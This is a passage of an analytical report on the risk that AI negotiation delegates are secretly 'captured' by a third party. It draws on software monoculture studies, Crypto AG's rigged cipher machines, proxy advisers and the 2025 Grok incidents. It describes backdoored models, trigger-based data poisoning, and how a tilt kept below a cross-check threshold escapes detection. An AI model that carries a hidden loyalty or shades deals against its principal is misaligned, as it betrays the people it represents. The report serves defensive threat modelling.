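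Bruce Schneier, who signed the 2003 report, later accepted much of this. *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (Schneier, 2010) names three flaws in the original argument, which apply to AI delegates to different degrees.

Computers running the same software still differ in their firewalls, updates and settings. The Storm worm infected at most 10 million of the more than a billion machines it could have reached. Delegates that share a model also differ in their instructions and tools, but this variety would probably protect them less, because a loyalty in the model would be present in all of them. Variety might still help if the loyalty has a narrow trigger, since many negotiations would never set it off.

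Schneier's next objection is that a company with two systems has to pay for two kinds of expertise and may end up with neither. One system locked down by experts can be much safer than two configured by amateurs. This objection applies well to principals who set up their own delegates, since a village council, for example, is unlikely to master several products.

The last claim, that a few suppliers provide very little diversity because "two is little better than one", is only partly true for captured delegates. Replacing a monopoly with two equal providers cuts the chance of total capture from 5% to 0.25%. But it almost doubles the chance that at least 40% of delegates are captured, from 5% to 9.75%, because capturing either provider is now enough. Moving from one provider to two therefore helps a lot if the worry is that everyone will lose at once, but makes things worse if losing half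 the market is already a disaster.

*Monoculture on the back of the envelope* (Geer, December 2005) cites research by Sean Gorman in which the danger rose sharply once a single platform reached 43% of the communicating machines. That threshold doesn't apply to AI delegate providers, even though ChatGPT's 46% share of users is just above it. A worm spreads from one machine to the next, so it spreads much better once similar machines are common enough. A captured provider already reaches all of its customers directly, so there is no reason to expect the damage to jump at any particular share.

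### Three kinds of attack

In October 2007, experts met at a workshop to advise the US Air Force, which planned to put nearly identical software on all its new desktop computers. The workshop report, *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider and Birman, 2008), concludes that the effect of a monoculture depends on the kind of attack.

Configuration attacks exploit mistakes in how someone has set up a machine. A monoculture helps protect against them, because experts can prepare one configuration carefully and everyone can use it. A principal using a delegate could make similar mistakes, such as forgetting to set a minimum price or letting the delegate sign contracts without approval. A widely used product with safe default settings would prevent many of these errors.

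Technology attacks exploit flaws in the software itself, and a monoculture makes them worse. A secret loyalty is an attack of this kind. The workshop's proposed remedy was automated diversity, in which the computer randomly rearranges each copy of a program, for example by changing where it stores things in memory. The program still works, but an attack that relies on the old arrangement usually crashes it instead of giving the attacker control. Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, concluded that a monoculture with automated diversity is a sensible defence.

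This remedy would do little against a captured model. The rearrangement works because it preserves everything the program is supposed to do and changes only the details an intruder relies on. A secret loyalty is part of the model's behaviour, so a change that preserved that behaviour would preserve the loyalty too. Someone would have to retrain the model to remove it.

Trust attacks start from one compromised machine and exploit the trust that other machines in the same group have in it. Here diversity helps the attacker, who can look for the weakest of several different systems and use it to reach the others. Suppose the upstream villages form a coalition, and their delegates tell one another the least that each would accept. If each village uses a different provider, an attacker who captures any one provider learns the whole coalition's limits. The workshop's advice was to reduce trust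 between members of a group. In the villages' case, each delegate would share only what the joint position requires.

### Would a dominant provider be harder to capture?

The best argument for concentration is that a large provider can afford better security. Vetting staff, filtering training data and testing models for hidden behaviour cost about the same no matter how many customers a model has, so a company with half the market can spread the cost over more of them. A rough calculation shows how much better its security would have to be to offset the greater damage from one capture.

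If ten equal providers each have a 5% chance of capture, a monopoly has a lower average captured share whenever its own chance is below 5%. To match the ten providers' variance in captured share, the monopoly must be ten times as hard to capture as each of them, with a chance of about 0.5%. To match their chance of losing at least 40% of delegates, it must be fifty times as hard to capture, with a chance of about 0.1%. Even modest security gains therefore justify concentration for someone who cares only about average losses, but someone who mainly fears a mass capture should demand very large gains.

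The evidence on whether size brings security is mixed. Geer and colleagues (2020) report that smaller financial firms suffer larger direct losses from cyber incidents than bigger ones, possibly because they invest less in security. Antivirus companies and email services also get better at spotting threats as they gain users, because they see more attacks. But Geer and colleagues also cite data on 300 organisations in which large firms, those with more than 5,000 employees, fixed known weaknesses more slowly than small ones. For weaknesses that nobody had yet exploited, large firms took a median of 47 days longer to fix half and 157 days longer to fix three quarters. The comparison is by number of employees, not market share, so it is weak evidence about AI providers.

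They also show that even a good defence is likely to fail under enough attacks. A firm that stops 99.9% of attacks has about a 1% chance of stopping 4,600 in a row. A small firm that stops 75% of attacks but faces just one is as safe as a large firm that stops 99.9% but faces 287. This calculation treats attempts as independent, which suits mass emails better than attempts to corrupt a model's training, because a provider that has blocked one poisoned dataset will probably block others like it. Still, a large provider's better security may only offset the additional attacks it faces.

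Brolley, Cimon and Riordan (2020), in *Efficient Cyber Risk*, model this contest for financial platforms. A client divides a transaction between two platforms and offers each a fee. The platforms then decide how much to spend on security, and a hacker decides how hard to attack each one. The chance that an attack succeeds is

1 − exp(−a / (λ + s))

where a is the hacker's effort, λ is the platform's basic security and s is what the platform adds. The hacker's reward grows with the amount of money on the platform. In large markets, a single merged platform suffers fewer successful attacks than two competing ones, but it charges so much more that clients end up worse off. Brolley and colleagues suggest keeping the platforms separate and requiring each to meet a minimum level of security spending.

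Part of the result comes from assuming that the client's distress grows with the square of the amount stolen from each platform. Under that assumption, dividing the money equally between two platforms halves the expected distress even if security stays the same. This is reasonable if large losses are disproportionately painful, but it builds in some of the preference for two platforms. AI providers may also have weaker incentives to invest in security than the platforms in the model, which lose their fee when a theft succeeds, because a provider with an undetected secret loyalty keeps collecting its fees. Minimum security rules therefore look at least as useful for delegates as for those platforms.

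### Is one model easier to inspect?

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, offer the most careful defence of relying on a single algorithm. In their main example, hiring, critics fear that if every employer ranks applicants with the same algorithm, anyone it ranks low will find no work. Hedden and Raghavan answer that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people end up without one whether employers use one algorithm or many. An applicant who narrowly loses one job is next in line for another.

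This resembles the result that the average captured share is p in every market, but hiring limits total losses in a way that delegation does not. In hiring, one applicant's loss is another's gain, and the number of jobs limits how many people can lose. A tilt can take value from every principal at once and pass it to the captor. Hedden and Raghavan recognise that their argument depends on this kind of limit. Delegation is closer to their example of film awards, where nothing prevents every jury from honouring the same actor, and where a shared ranking would exclude more people.

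Hedden and Raghavan's point about inspection applies better to delegates. With one hiring algorithm, the results follow directly from its ranking, so discrimination is easier to find and correct. With many, the results also depend on how the algorithms interact and which employer hires first. Similarly, auditors with ten weeks could study one delegate model the whole time or ten models for a week each. But Hedden and Raghavan consider faults that nobody is trying to hide, whereas a captor will hide the delegate's loyalty. A monopoly also rules out an easy check for that loyalty, which is to give two providers' delegates the same negotiation and compare their offers.

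They also raise a related problem, which they think may be the most compelling objection to monoculture. In their simulations, a series of people choose between two options, each picking whichever has done better so far. If the better option has an unlucky start, everyone may abandon it. Separate groups that don't share information make this collective mistake less often, because each group gets its own chance to find the better option. Similarly, if everyone uses the same delegate provider, they might never learn what an honest one would have won for them.

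Hedden and Raghavan propose getting the benefits of variety from a single system by combining many algorithms into one, called an ensemble. They simulated hiring from a pool of 1,000 candidates whose quality each employer could estimate only roughly. Averaging all the estimates and giving every employer the result produced the best hires. Employers using separate algorithms did almost as well, and those sharing one ordinary algorithm did worse.

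Averaging works there because the errors are random and partly cancel out. (Hedden and Raghavan call it implausible that real algorithms' errors are fully independent.) A tilt doesn't cancel out this way. If delegates average the offers of ten models, and one model shades its offers by 3%, every principal loses 0.3%, so the average loss is the same as before but shared by everyone.

Using the median offer works better than using the average. If a delegate asks three independent models and uses the median offer, a captor can control the result only by capturing at least two of them. The probability of that is 0.7% when each model's chance of capture, p, is 5%. With five models, the probability of a captured majority is about 0.1%. A single captured model can still move the result, but no further than a neighbouring honest offer. This method is expensive because the principal pays for several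 models on every move, and whoever runs the software that combines their offers becomes a new target. Hedden and Raghavan also doubt that ensembles will always be practical, because someone has to reproduce the work of every member.

They expect competition to limit the harm from monoculture. An employer that spots good candidates the shared algorithm overlooks can profit by hiring them, so employers have a reason to look for independent information. A principal who leaves a captured provider also gains, but cannot see the gain, so competition is likely to limit the harm much less among delegates.

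### Vetoes and majorities

When more than two parties negotiate, the better market depends on how many captured delegates it takes to do harm. Suppose ten communities share the river basin, and either all use one provider or each uses a different one. With p at 5%, the captor's chances under three common rules are as follows.

| Rule, and what the captor wants | Delegates needed | All on one provider | Ten different providers |
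|---|---|---|---|
| Any community can veto; the captor wants to block a deal | 1 | 5% | 40% |
| A majority decides; the captor wants to pass a deal | 6 | 5% | about 3 in a million |
| Everyone must agree; the captor wants to pass a deal | 10 | 5% | about 1 in 10 trillion |

The 40% comes from 1 − 0.95¹⁰. Geer used the same formula in 2005 to show that a company with 5,000 computer users has a better than even chance of infection if each user's risk is only 1 in 7,200. If the ten communities instead chose providers at random in proportion to the consumer market shares of May 2026, several would probably share a provider, and the chance that at least one community had a captured delegate would be about 18%.

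A concentrated market is therefore safer under a veto rule when the captor wants to prevent agreement. An irrigation company that profits from the existing arrangement, for example, would need only one delegate to keep finding reasons to refuse. Concentration is also safer for anything else a single delegate can ruin, such as the secrecy of a coalition's limits. Under majority voting, a diverse market is safer as long as each provider is more likely to be honest than captured. Diversity can be safer even when the harm takes far less than a majority. If two captured delegates out of ten are enough, the chance of harm is 8.6% with ten providers, somewhat worse than the 5% with one. If it takes three, the chance with ten providers is only 1.2%.

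When delegates come from different providers and must agree unanimously, one captured provider can easily block an agreement but would find it almost impossible to push a bad one through. This is probably a good trade-off for the dam, because the communities can try again with new delegates after a blocked agreement but can't undo a flood. The trade-off would be different if delay were the greater danger, for instance if the downstream farmers faced ruin without a water-sharing agreement before the next drought.

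The communities could also adapt the veto rule to the market. Requiring two vetoes instead of one would cut a captor's chance of blocking a deal from 40% to 8.6%, but the upstream community could no longer protect a forest that no one else holds sacred. A gentler change would keep the single veto but require the community's own people to confirm it. A captured delegate could still mislead them, but it would have to persuade them to refuse an offer, and they could first ask another provider's model for a second opinion.

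## Has one supplier to many parties been captured before?

Yes, and the clearest case is the Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than 120 governments. The CIA owned it for nearly half a century from 1970, at first in partnership with West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND. Two other cases are weaker examples of capture but closer to AI delegates in some respects. Two firms advise most large investors on how to vote at company meetings, though nobody has shown that either secretly serves a captor. And in 2025 the chatbot Grok gave skewed answers across the social network X, and users noticed within a day or two.

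### Crypto AG

Crypto AG, based near Zug, made machines that diplomats, soldiers and spies used to encrypt their messages. Its founder, Boris Hagelin, had supplied the US Army in the Second World War. The Daily Herald's *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*, a reprint of the Washington Post's February 2020 investigation, describes how Hagelin agreed in 1951 to sell his best machines only to countries that the United States approved. In June 1970, as he prepared to retire, the CIA and West Germany's BND bought the company. A Liechtenstein law firm concealed the new owners' identities by using shares that carried no names, and only one member of the company's new board knew who they were. Most employees never found out, so the sales staff could vouch for the machines in good faith.

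The machines generated a long stream of apparently random characters and combined it with the message. A recipient with the same key generated the same stream and removed it. An eavesdropper who couldn't predict the stream couldn't read the message. Peter Jenks, an analyst at the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes for the US government, realised that a circuit could produce a stream that looked random but repeated itself soon enough for a powerful computer to find the pattern. This sometimes cut decryption time from months to seconds. The company sold secure machines to friendly governments and rigged ones to the rest.

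The owners required that a rigged cipher pass the usual statistical tests and that its weakness look like a mistake if anyone found it. Someone secretly biasing an AI delegate would probably want the same two things.

### How much the owners could read

The Daily Herald puts the number of customers at more than 120 countries, while *Operation Rubicon*, by Dobson, Dymydiuk and Mainwaring, puts it at over sixty. Some customers received secure machines, so neither figure is a count of victims. Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*, a detailed history by two specialists who advised the journalists, describes the company as the preferred supplier to 80–90% of the world market at its height. If that was its market share, it alone contributed between 0.64 and 0.81 to H. Consumer AI looks that concentrated only if one counts every session.

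In 1977 the NSA could read about 57% of the enciphered messages it intercepted. The agencies estimated that without Crypto AG the figure would have been 29% or less. By the end of the decade the NSA was reading 96% of the traffic it intercepted from Crypto AG's electronic machines, compared with about 7% from the new machines of Gretag, an independent Swiss rival.

All these numbers come from internal CIA and BND histories written by people who were proud of the operation. The GPDel, the Swiss parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services, examined the CIA history. In its report, *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), the committee accepted the history as authentic but noted that some of its details about Switzerland are wrong.

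Some of the intercepted messages concerned negotiations. In September 1978 Jimmy Carter brought Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, and Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, to Camp David to negotiate a peace agreement. While Carter mediated, the NSA read Sadat's messages to Cairo. According to Swissinfo's *How manipulated Swiss tech shaped world politics*, the CIA's history calls this access "priceless".

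The talks over the American hostages in Iran are an even closer parallel to captured delegates on both sides. The United States and Iran negotiated through Algeria, and both Iran and Algeria used Crypto AG's machines. Bobby Ray Inman, who then ran the NSA, recalled that Carter regularly called to ask how Tehran was reacting to the latest messages, and that the agency could answer about 85% of the time. Iran could not have protected itself just by buying better machines, because the Americans were also reading Algeria's messages.

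### Why most governments trusted it and two did not

Crypto AG's nationality was one of its main attractions. Switzerland is committed to neutrality and belongs to no military alliance, so other states have little reason to fear it, and Swiss companies benefit from this reputation abroad. The GPDel points out that the same reputation gives foreign intelligence services a reason to use Swiss companies as cover. Neutrality therefore made Crypto AG both easier to trust and more valuable to capture. An AI provider that both sides of a dispute accepted as neutral could easily become a target for the same reason.

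The Soviet Union and China never bought from Crypto AG. They suspected, correctly, that it had ties to the West, and they had the expertise to make their own strong ciphers. The Soviet Union had replaced all its cipher systems in 1948, and American codebreakers could not read the new ones. Iraq later largely stopped buying foreign systems because Saddam Hussein insisted on domestic production.

Even the Soviet Union and China were not fully protected. The CIA's history suggests that American spies learned a great deal about both by reading what other countries wrote about dealing with them. River villages that tell allies their limits are exposed in the same way.

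### What the customers suspected

Several customers found real weaknesses, and some complained more than once. The company usually kept their business.

| Customer | Reason for suspicion | The company's response | What the customer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy and Egypt, 1976 | They found a weakness in the H-460 machine | It installed new ciphers, which the NSA could still read with more computing power | Accepted the repair |
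| Argentina, 1979 | Its navy found a flaw in the newer HC-500 series | The chief executive brought a fix designed by the NSA | Accepted the fix |
| Argentina, 1982 | It believed that Britain had read its messages in the Falklands War | The company's scientific adviser blamed an old voice scrambler | Kept buying |
| Egypt, 1980s | It had persistent but vague doubts | The adviser questioned the Egyptians and concluded that they were guessing | Switched to an Austrian supplier |
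| Iran, 1992 | Ronald Reagan had revealed in 1986 that the US was reading messages from Libya, another customer | It paid $1 million to free an arrested salesman | Resumed buying almost immediately |

The Iranian case is less clear than the table suggests. The Daily Herald presents the arrest of the salesman, Hans Bühler, as Iran finally acting on its suspicions. But the Crypto Museum reports that the CIA came to think Iran had probably seized him to exchange for an Iranian held in Switzerland.

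The customers' main difficulty was telling sabotage from bad engineering. Each repair removed the flaw they had found, which looked like good service. Kjell-Ove Widman, the mathematician the agencies installed as scientific adviser, openly discussed old weaknesses with customers and told them the ciphers predated him. His improved cipher resisted the attacks customers could try, but the NSA could read it just as easily. A provider that responds to complaints about a biased model by releasing a new version could reassure its customers in the same way, whether or not the new version is still biased.

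Some of the company's engineers also grew suspicious. Peter Frutiger lost his job in 1977 after his repairs to Syria's machines stopped the NSA from reading Syrian traffic. Jürg Spörndli worked out that an attacker who knew just 100 characters of a message could break the HC-500 cipher. The owners responded with a replacement cipher that was harder to break but still readable.

Publicity did more damage than any of these discoveries. Bühler, who had known nothing about the operation, came home after nine months in prison and told journalists about his suspicions. At least half a dozen countries then cancelled or suspended their contracts, including Italy, Saudi Arabia and Indonesia. But the Swiss police, who investigated in 1994 and 1995, could not prove manipulation or identify the owners. Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had known since the autumn of 1993 that foreign agencies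 were behind the company, but it told the police it had no sign of this. The full story came out only in February 2020, after journalists obtained the two internal histories. The CIA had sold the company's assets in 2018.

### Would a rival's machines have been safer?

Buyers of cipher machines usually could not have escaped Western intelligence by switching manufacturers. The Crypto Museum lists 19 manufacturers that appear in CIA and BND documents. Western intelligence owned three of them and had some control over another 14, including Siemens, Philips and Motorola. Only Gretag and the Australian company RanData were outside its control. If each company had had an independent 5% chance of capture, about one would have been captured, rather than 17.

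That comparison exaggerates the problem somewhat. The list is incomplete, covers several decades, and comes from documents that would be expected to mention companies the agencies controlled. The agencies' control also varied. The BND had influence over Mils Electronic, Egypt's new Austrian supplier, but many of the company's machines used one-time pads, which are unbreakable if each random key is used only once. The Crypto Museum considers it unclear how far the agencies could weaken the company's other products.

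Still, the captures weren't independent. The BND approached new cipher companies and offered help with algorithms and export licences if they made their products readable. Companies that refused got no help, and some faced smear campaigns. The agencies' influence over licences also helped them keep customers. When Chile threatened to buy from an American company, Datotek, Widman replied that Datotek would never get permission to export. He knew the NSA would back him up, and Datotek was under the agencies' control anyway. A government that licenses every AI provider in its territory could put similar pressure on them, however many there were.

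A customer leaving Crypto AG could easily have moved to another compromised supplier, Omnisec, which was one of its largest competitors. Omnisec split off from Gretag in 1987, and Swissinfo's *Second Swiss firm allegedly sold encrypted spying devices* reports that the NSA made contact with it in 1989 through Ueli Maurer, a cryptologist who advised the company. Omnisec later sold weak OC-500 machines to several Swiss federal agencies and to UBS, the country's largest bank. According to SecurityWeek, it also sold manipulated equipment to foreign governments and armies. The GPDel does not name Omnisec but confirms that a Swiss manufacturer other than Crypto AG supplied insecure devices to the federal government and two large companies. The Crypto Museum goes further and lists Omnisec among the companies the CIA owned.

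Gretag did offer real protection, as the 7% figure suggests, and the BND saw it as the biggest danger to the operation. Crypto AG cut its prices to keep customers from switching to Gretag, and the agencies spread rumours about Gretag's machines. In 1991 the American telephone company AT&T bought Gretag with encouragement from the CIA, which hoped to gain control of the encryption used for SWIFT, the international messaging system for banks. But Gretag had sold that part of its business to Omnisec just before the deal.

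Switzerland itself avoided Crypto AG's rigged machines. The GPDel says this was partly because the authorities could inspect the devices and influence their design, and concludes that the country needs domestic suppliers. But Omnisec was a domestic supplier too, and the authorities noticed its weak machines only in the mid-2000s. A domestic supplier probably helps only if the customer also has experts who check what it buys.

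### The machines leaked secrets but did not bargain

Crypto AG's machines could reveal a negotiator's position, but they couldn't make concessions on the negotiator's behalf. Suppose the downstream farmers would pay up to $60 million for water and the upstream community would accept as little as $40 million. If neither knows the other's limit, they might settle on $50 million. If the farmers learn the upstream limit, they could hold out for $41 million and save $9 million. A leak can therefore cost the upstream community as much as a bad negotiator would. But somebody has to intercept the message, decrypt it, and pass it to someone at the table who can use it, and the upstream community can still refuse the offer. A captured delegate could propose $41 million and accept it, even if the farmers knew nothing about the arrangement.

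The Americans also had to be careful about how they used what they learned. When Reagan justified air strikes on Libya in 1986 by describing Libyan messages, he gave every other Crypto AG customer a reason to worry. A captured delegate that quietly accepts a worse price reveals much less about its capture. Crypto AG is therefore good evidence that a supplier can stay captured for decades, but captured delegates might do more harm than it did.

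The comparison could overstate the danger in other ways. Anyone who finds the weakness in a cipher can exploit it. The Crypto Museum reports that the Dutch navy could read messages from Argentina's machines and shared the method with Britain during the Falklands War. A model loyal to one captor wouldn't automatically help another. Governments also kept their cipher machines for many years, whereas AI customers replace their models often. Even so, the CIA and the BND rigged each new generation of machines.

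### Two firms that advise investors

Shareholders vote on directors, executives' pay and mergers. A large fund may own shares in thousands of companies and have little time to study each vote, so it often pays a proxy adviser for recommendations. The encyclopaedia article *Institutional Shareholder Services* gives the company of that name (ISS) 48% of the proxy advice market in 2021 and its rival Glass Lewis 42%. These two shares alone produce an H of about 0.41, similar to that for web visits to AI assistants in October 2026.

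The proxy adviser ISS has more than 3,000 clients worldwide, according to Georgetown University's *Proxy Advisors* (2026). Critics worry most about smaller investment firms, which may hand over their voting decisions almost entirely because they can't afford to research them. ISS often casts its clients' votes as well, so it effectively acts as a delegate for any client that accepts every recommendation.

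The main conflict of interest is that an adviser can sell services to the companies it assesses. ISS's subsidiary ISS-Corporate advises companies on governance and executive pay, and a company might reasonably wonder whether buying that advice would earn it a more favorable recommendation. ISS says it keeps the two businesses separate. *Shareholder Engagement* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) reports that the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, is examining such conflicts as part of an investigation of both firms. Several state attorneys general, including those of Texas, Florida and Missouri, have accused the firms of misleading investors by basing advice on environmental and social causes rather than financial performance.

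None of this proves capture. The subsidiary and the advisers' general voting policies are public knowledge, and clients can accept or reject those policies. The comparison is useful mainly because researchers can measure how much a dominant adviser influences its clients' decisions.

Counting how often investors follow ISS would exaggerate its influence, since they may have disliked the same director or pay package anyway. Choi, Fisch and Kahan, three American law professors, tried to allow for this in a 2010 study of director elections and estimated that an ISS recommendation shifted 6–10% of the votes.

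In 2016 the economists Malenko and Shen found a larger effect in votes on executive pay. ISS looked more closely at companies whose shareholder returns fell below a threshold, so those companies were more likely to get a negative recommendation. Companies just above and just below the threshold were otherwise very similar, so any difference in their votes probably came from ISS. A negative recommendation cut support by about 25 percentage points.

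A 25-point drop in support would turn a 70% majority into a 45% defeat, but it would only reduce 95% support to 70%. Most pay votes pass comfortably, so even a strongly biased adviser would often not change the result. Someone who had captured an adviser would do best to save its influence for close votes, where a small push could change the result without surprising anyone.

### Investors look for other advice

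Investors have started to rely less on a single source of advice. In October 2025 Glass Lewis announced that from 2027 it would stop issuing one standard set of recommendations and offer clients a choice of approaches. That December, a presidential order directed several federal agencies to review the industry, according to Sodali's *The New Proxy Advisory Landscape and Its Expected Impact on Issuers* (2026). Today's General Counsel's *Shareholder Votes May Become Less Predictable as Proxy Advisors Face Regulation* (2026) reports that the banks JPMorgan and Wells Fargo were dropping the advisers and making their voting decisions in-house. Mondaq's *ISS Identifies Early Trends in 2026 Proxy Season* notes that some funds have also expanded pass-through voting, which lets a fund's investors decide how it votes their shares.

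So far the votes have changed little. Jones, Vanbastelaer and Grantz (2026), in *The 2026 Proxy Season in Progress*, found results roughly in line with recent years, with few proposals failing. Carter, Carlock and colleagues (2026), in *Staying Alive*, conclude that ISS still mattered in 2026 and that its negative recommendations often carried more weight than before. Both groups work for consultancies whose clients have a stake in these votes.

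This doesn't mean the new arrangements have failed. Jones and colleagues observe that advisers and large investors already agree on most of the pay practices that deserve opposition. If the advisers are honest and competent, an investor who stops listening to them should usually vote the same way as before. The benefit of independent advice would appear only if an adviser became corrupt or made a serious mistake. The first investors to leave may also be those who depended on the advisers least, since a bank like JPMorgan can afford its own analysts.

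Bringing decisions in-house could also create a new dependence. JPMorgan and Wells Fargo reportedly plan to use new technology tools, and other investors have begun to use AI in voting. If many of them build their tools on the same model, a single supplier that none of them thinks of as an adviser will have replaced two competing advisers.

### Grok

The Grok incidents involved an AI provider and were much shorter. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody at xAI changed the instructions for the version of Grok that replies to posts on X. Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about baseball and other unrelated subjects. Users noticed the same day, and journalists soon reported it.

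xAI explained the next day that an unauthorised modification had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, in breach of the company's policies. It did not name the person responsible. The company promised to publish Grok's instructions, require a review before employees could change them, and have staff monitor its answers around the clock. It had faced a similar problem in February, when users found an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder blamed an employee who had added it without approval.

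The July incident, in which Grok 4 consulted Musk's views, had a different cause. xAI released the model on the evening of 9 July, and within two days users had noticed that it was searching for Musk's posts. The programmer Simon Willison asked Grok which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, and saw it look up what Musk had written. He then got Grok to reproduce its instructions and found nothing that told it to do this. He guessed that the model had inferred whose opinion to consult from who had made it. xAI's explanation a few days later matched his guess, and the company changed the instructions to discourage the behaviour.

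Publishing a model's instructions would therefore have helped users understand what happened in May, but would not have revealed the cause in July. A principal who inspects a delegate's instructions could likewise miss a bias that comes from the model's training.

Competition between chatbots limited how many people saw the altered answers, since most people used other assistants. It didn't protect people reading Grok's replies on X, where the platform's own chatbot was the obvious one to ask. People could also spot the problem without a second provider. In May the answers were absurdly off-topic and public, so thousands of people could compare them. In July Grok displayed its searches as it worked. With a small tilt in private negotiations, people would have neither absurd public answers to compare nor a display of the searches behind them.

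## Does using several providers make capture independent?

Using several providers makes capture only partly independent. Separate companies have separate staff, owners and security, so an insider who alters one company's model does not alter its rivals' models. But providers train on much of the same public text, often rent computers from the same cloud hosts, and may answer to the same government. A captor who works through any of these could reach several providers at once. How much a second or third provider protects a principal depends on how much of the risk comes from these shared sources, and on what the principal has the extra providers do.

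### Four ways to use more than one provider

A principal with many deals can spread them across providers. A retailer with 300 supplier contracts might negotiate 100 of them on each of three companies' models. (Most large firms already use several model families, but usually for different jobs.) As in the market as a whole, this leaves the average loss unchanged but makes it less likely that everything is lost at once. If each provider has an independent 5% chance of capture, the chance that a captor holds all three is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. The retailer can also compare results and investigate a provider whose contracts keep coming out worse. A community with only one dam to negotiate can't spread its risk this way.

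Drawing the provider by lot works even for a single deal, because it makes the principal hard to target. Suppose the construction firm that wants the dam can capture only one of three providers. If it knows which provider the upstream community uses, it can capture that one and control the community's delegate. If the community draws lots on the morning the talks begin, the firm has a one in three chance of having captured the right provider. But a lottery does nothing against a captor who exploits whatever deals come along, since the chance of drawing a captured provider is still 5% on average.

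The community should use dice or a public lottery to pick providers rather than ask a model to choose. A captured model could nominate its own provider, and honest models are poor at choosing differently from one another. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave people and 16 language models open-ended prompts, such as naming a city, and rewarded them for answering differently from a partner of the same kind. Two people gave the same answer 3.5% of the time, while two copies of the same model did so 27% of the time. If many principals let their models pick the provider, their picks would probably bunch together too.

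A third design has one provider's model negotiate and another's check the draft before it becomes binding. A bad deal then goes through only if the captor controls both providers or the honest checker misses the problem. Engineers have long used this arrangement. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes the Airbus A310, in which two programs controlled the wing flaps and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by more than a set amount. On the railways around Gothenburg, signals turned red when two programs disagreed.

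Those systems had a safe option during a disagreement. A community can usually refuse to sign and keep talking. That delay protects its forest but might ruin farmers who need water this year. The check also has to ignore small differences, because two honest models will rarely make identical offers. A captor can therefore avoid detection by keeping the tilt below the check's threshold. A captured checker could also delay good deals by objecting to them.

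With a majority of three, models from three providers consider every move, and the delegate acts only if at least two agree. (For prices, this is the median method described earlier.) One captured provider then can't push a deal through or block it, and the delegate can settle most disagreements without waiting for a human.

### What a common cause does to the majority

With three providers and independent 5% risks, the 0.7% chance of a captured majority given earlier is the chance that the captor holds exactly two providers plus the chance that it holds all three:

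3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.0071 + 0.0001 = 0.7%

This is about a seventh of the risk with one provider.

Now suppose that 2 of the 5 percentage points come from a common cause, such as a poisoned dataset that all three providers use. There is a 2% chance that the captor gets all three together. In the other 98% of cases, each provider has its own independent risk of about 3.06%, which keeps its total at 5% (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0306). The captor's chance of a majority is now

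0.02 + 0.98 × (3 × 0.0306² × 0.9694 + 0.0306³) = 0.02 + 0.0027 = 2.3%

Each provider is as trustworthy as before, but the captor is three times as likely to get a majority. Nearly nine tenths of that risk comes from the common cause, and adding providers can't remove it. The same limit applies to the other designs.

| Design | What the captor must hold | All risks independent | 2 of 5 points from a common cause |
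|---|---|---|---|
| One provider | That provider | 5% | 5% |
| Deals spread over three providers | All three, to control every deal | 0.01% | 2.0% |
| One provider checks another | Both | 0.25% | 2.1% |
| Majority of three | Two or more | 0.7% | 2.3% |
| Majority of five | Three or more | 0.1% | 2.0% |

If the risks are independent, the table gives a principal good reason to pay for five providers instead of three. If the providers share the common cause, the fourth and fifth together cut the risk by only about a quarter of a percentage point. The principal would do better to replace one of the three with a provider that doesn't share the cause.

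Nobody can say how much of the real risk is shared among providers. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish whether separately written programs fail independently when failures are extremely rare. Engineers could at least run that software millions of times, but there are only a few large AI providers and no reliable record of past captures. Any estimate of the shared risk therefore has to be based on what the providers have in common.

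### What could capture several providers at once

Poisoned public data is the common cause with the best experimental evidence. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models of four sizes from scratch, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. A successfully poisoned model wrote normally until the trigger appeared, then produced gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, the figure mentioned earlier, even though 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

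Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make larger models harder to poison. If a fixed number of pages is enough, an attacker can post one batch on the public web and possibly affect every provider that collects it, large or small. A captor who is a party to the talks could then deliver the trigger simply by writing it into an offer.

A tilt is much more complex than gibberish, however. Souly and colleagues also trained models to switch from English to German and to comply with harmful requests, but these too are simple reactions to a trigger. To produce a useful tilt, the model must work out which terms favour the captor and concede them plausibly. Training on more clean text also slowly weakened the language-switching attack. Because providers choose and filter their data differently, the poisoned pages would have to get past every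 provider's filters to capture all of them.

If two providers run their models on the same company's cloud, someone inside that company who can add hidden instructions to one model might be able to do the same to the other. A principal can reduce this risk by asking where each model runs and choosing providers with different hosts.

A government can pressure every provider in its territory, much as Western intelligence agencies did with most makers of cipher machines. Using three providers from one country may therefore protect a principal from this kind of capture little better than using one. Adding a provider from a rival country would help, but it would reveal the principal's negotiating position to a company that the rival government can pressure.

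Developers also train models on other models' answers, and a model trained this way may pick up any bias those answers show. A loyalty with a narrow trigger would be less likely to spread this way, because ordinary answers would rarely show it. Outsiders often can't tell which models have such links. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) knew of no publicly stated relationship between Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3. Yet in their paper, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, the two gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, so a principal would have gained almost nothing by using one to check the other.

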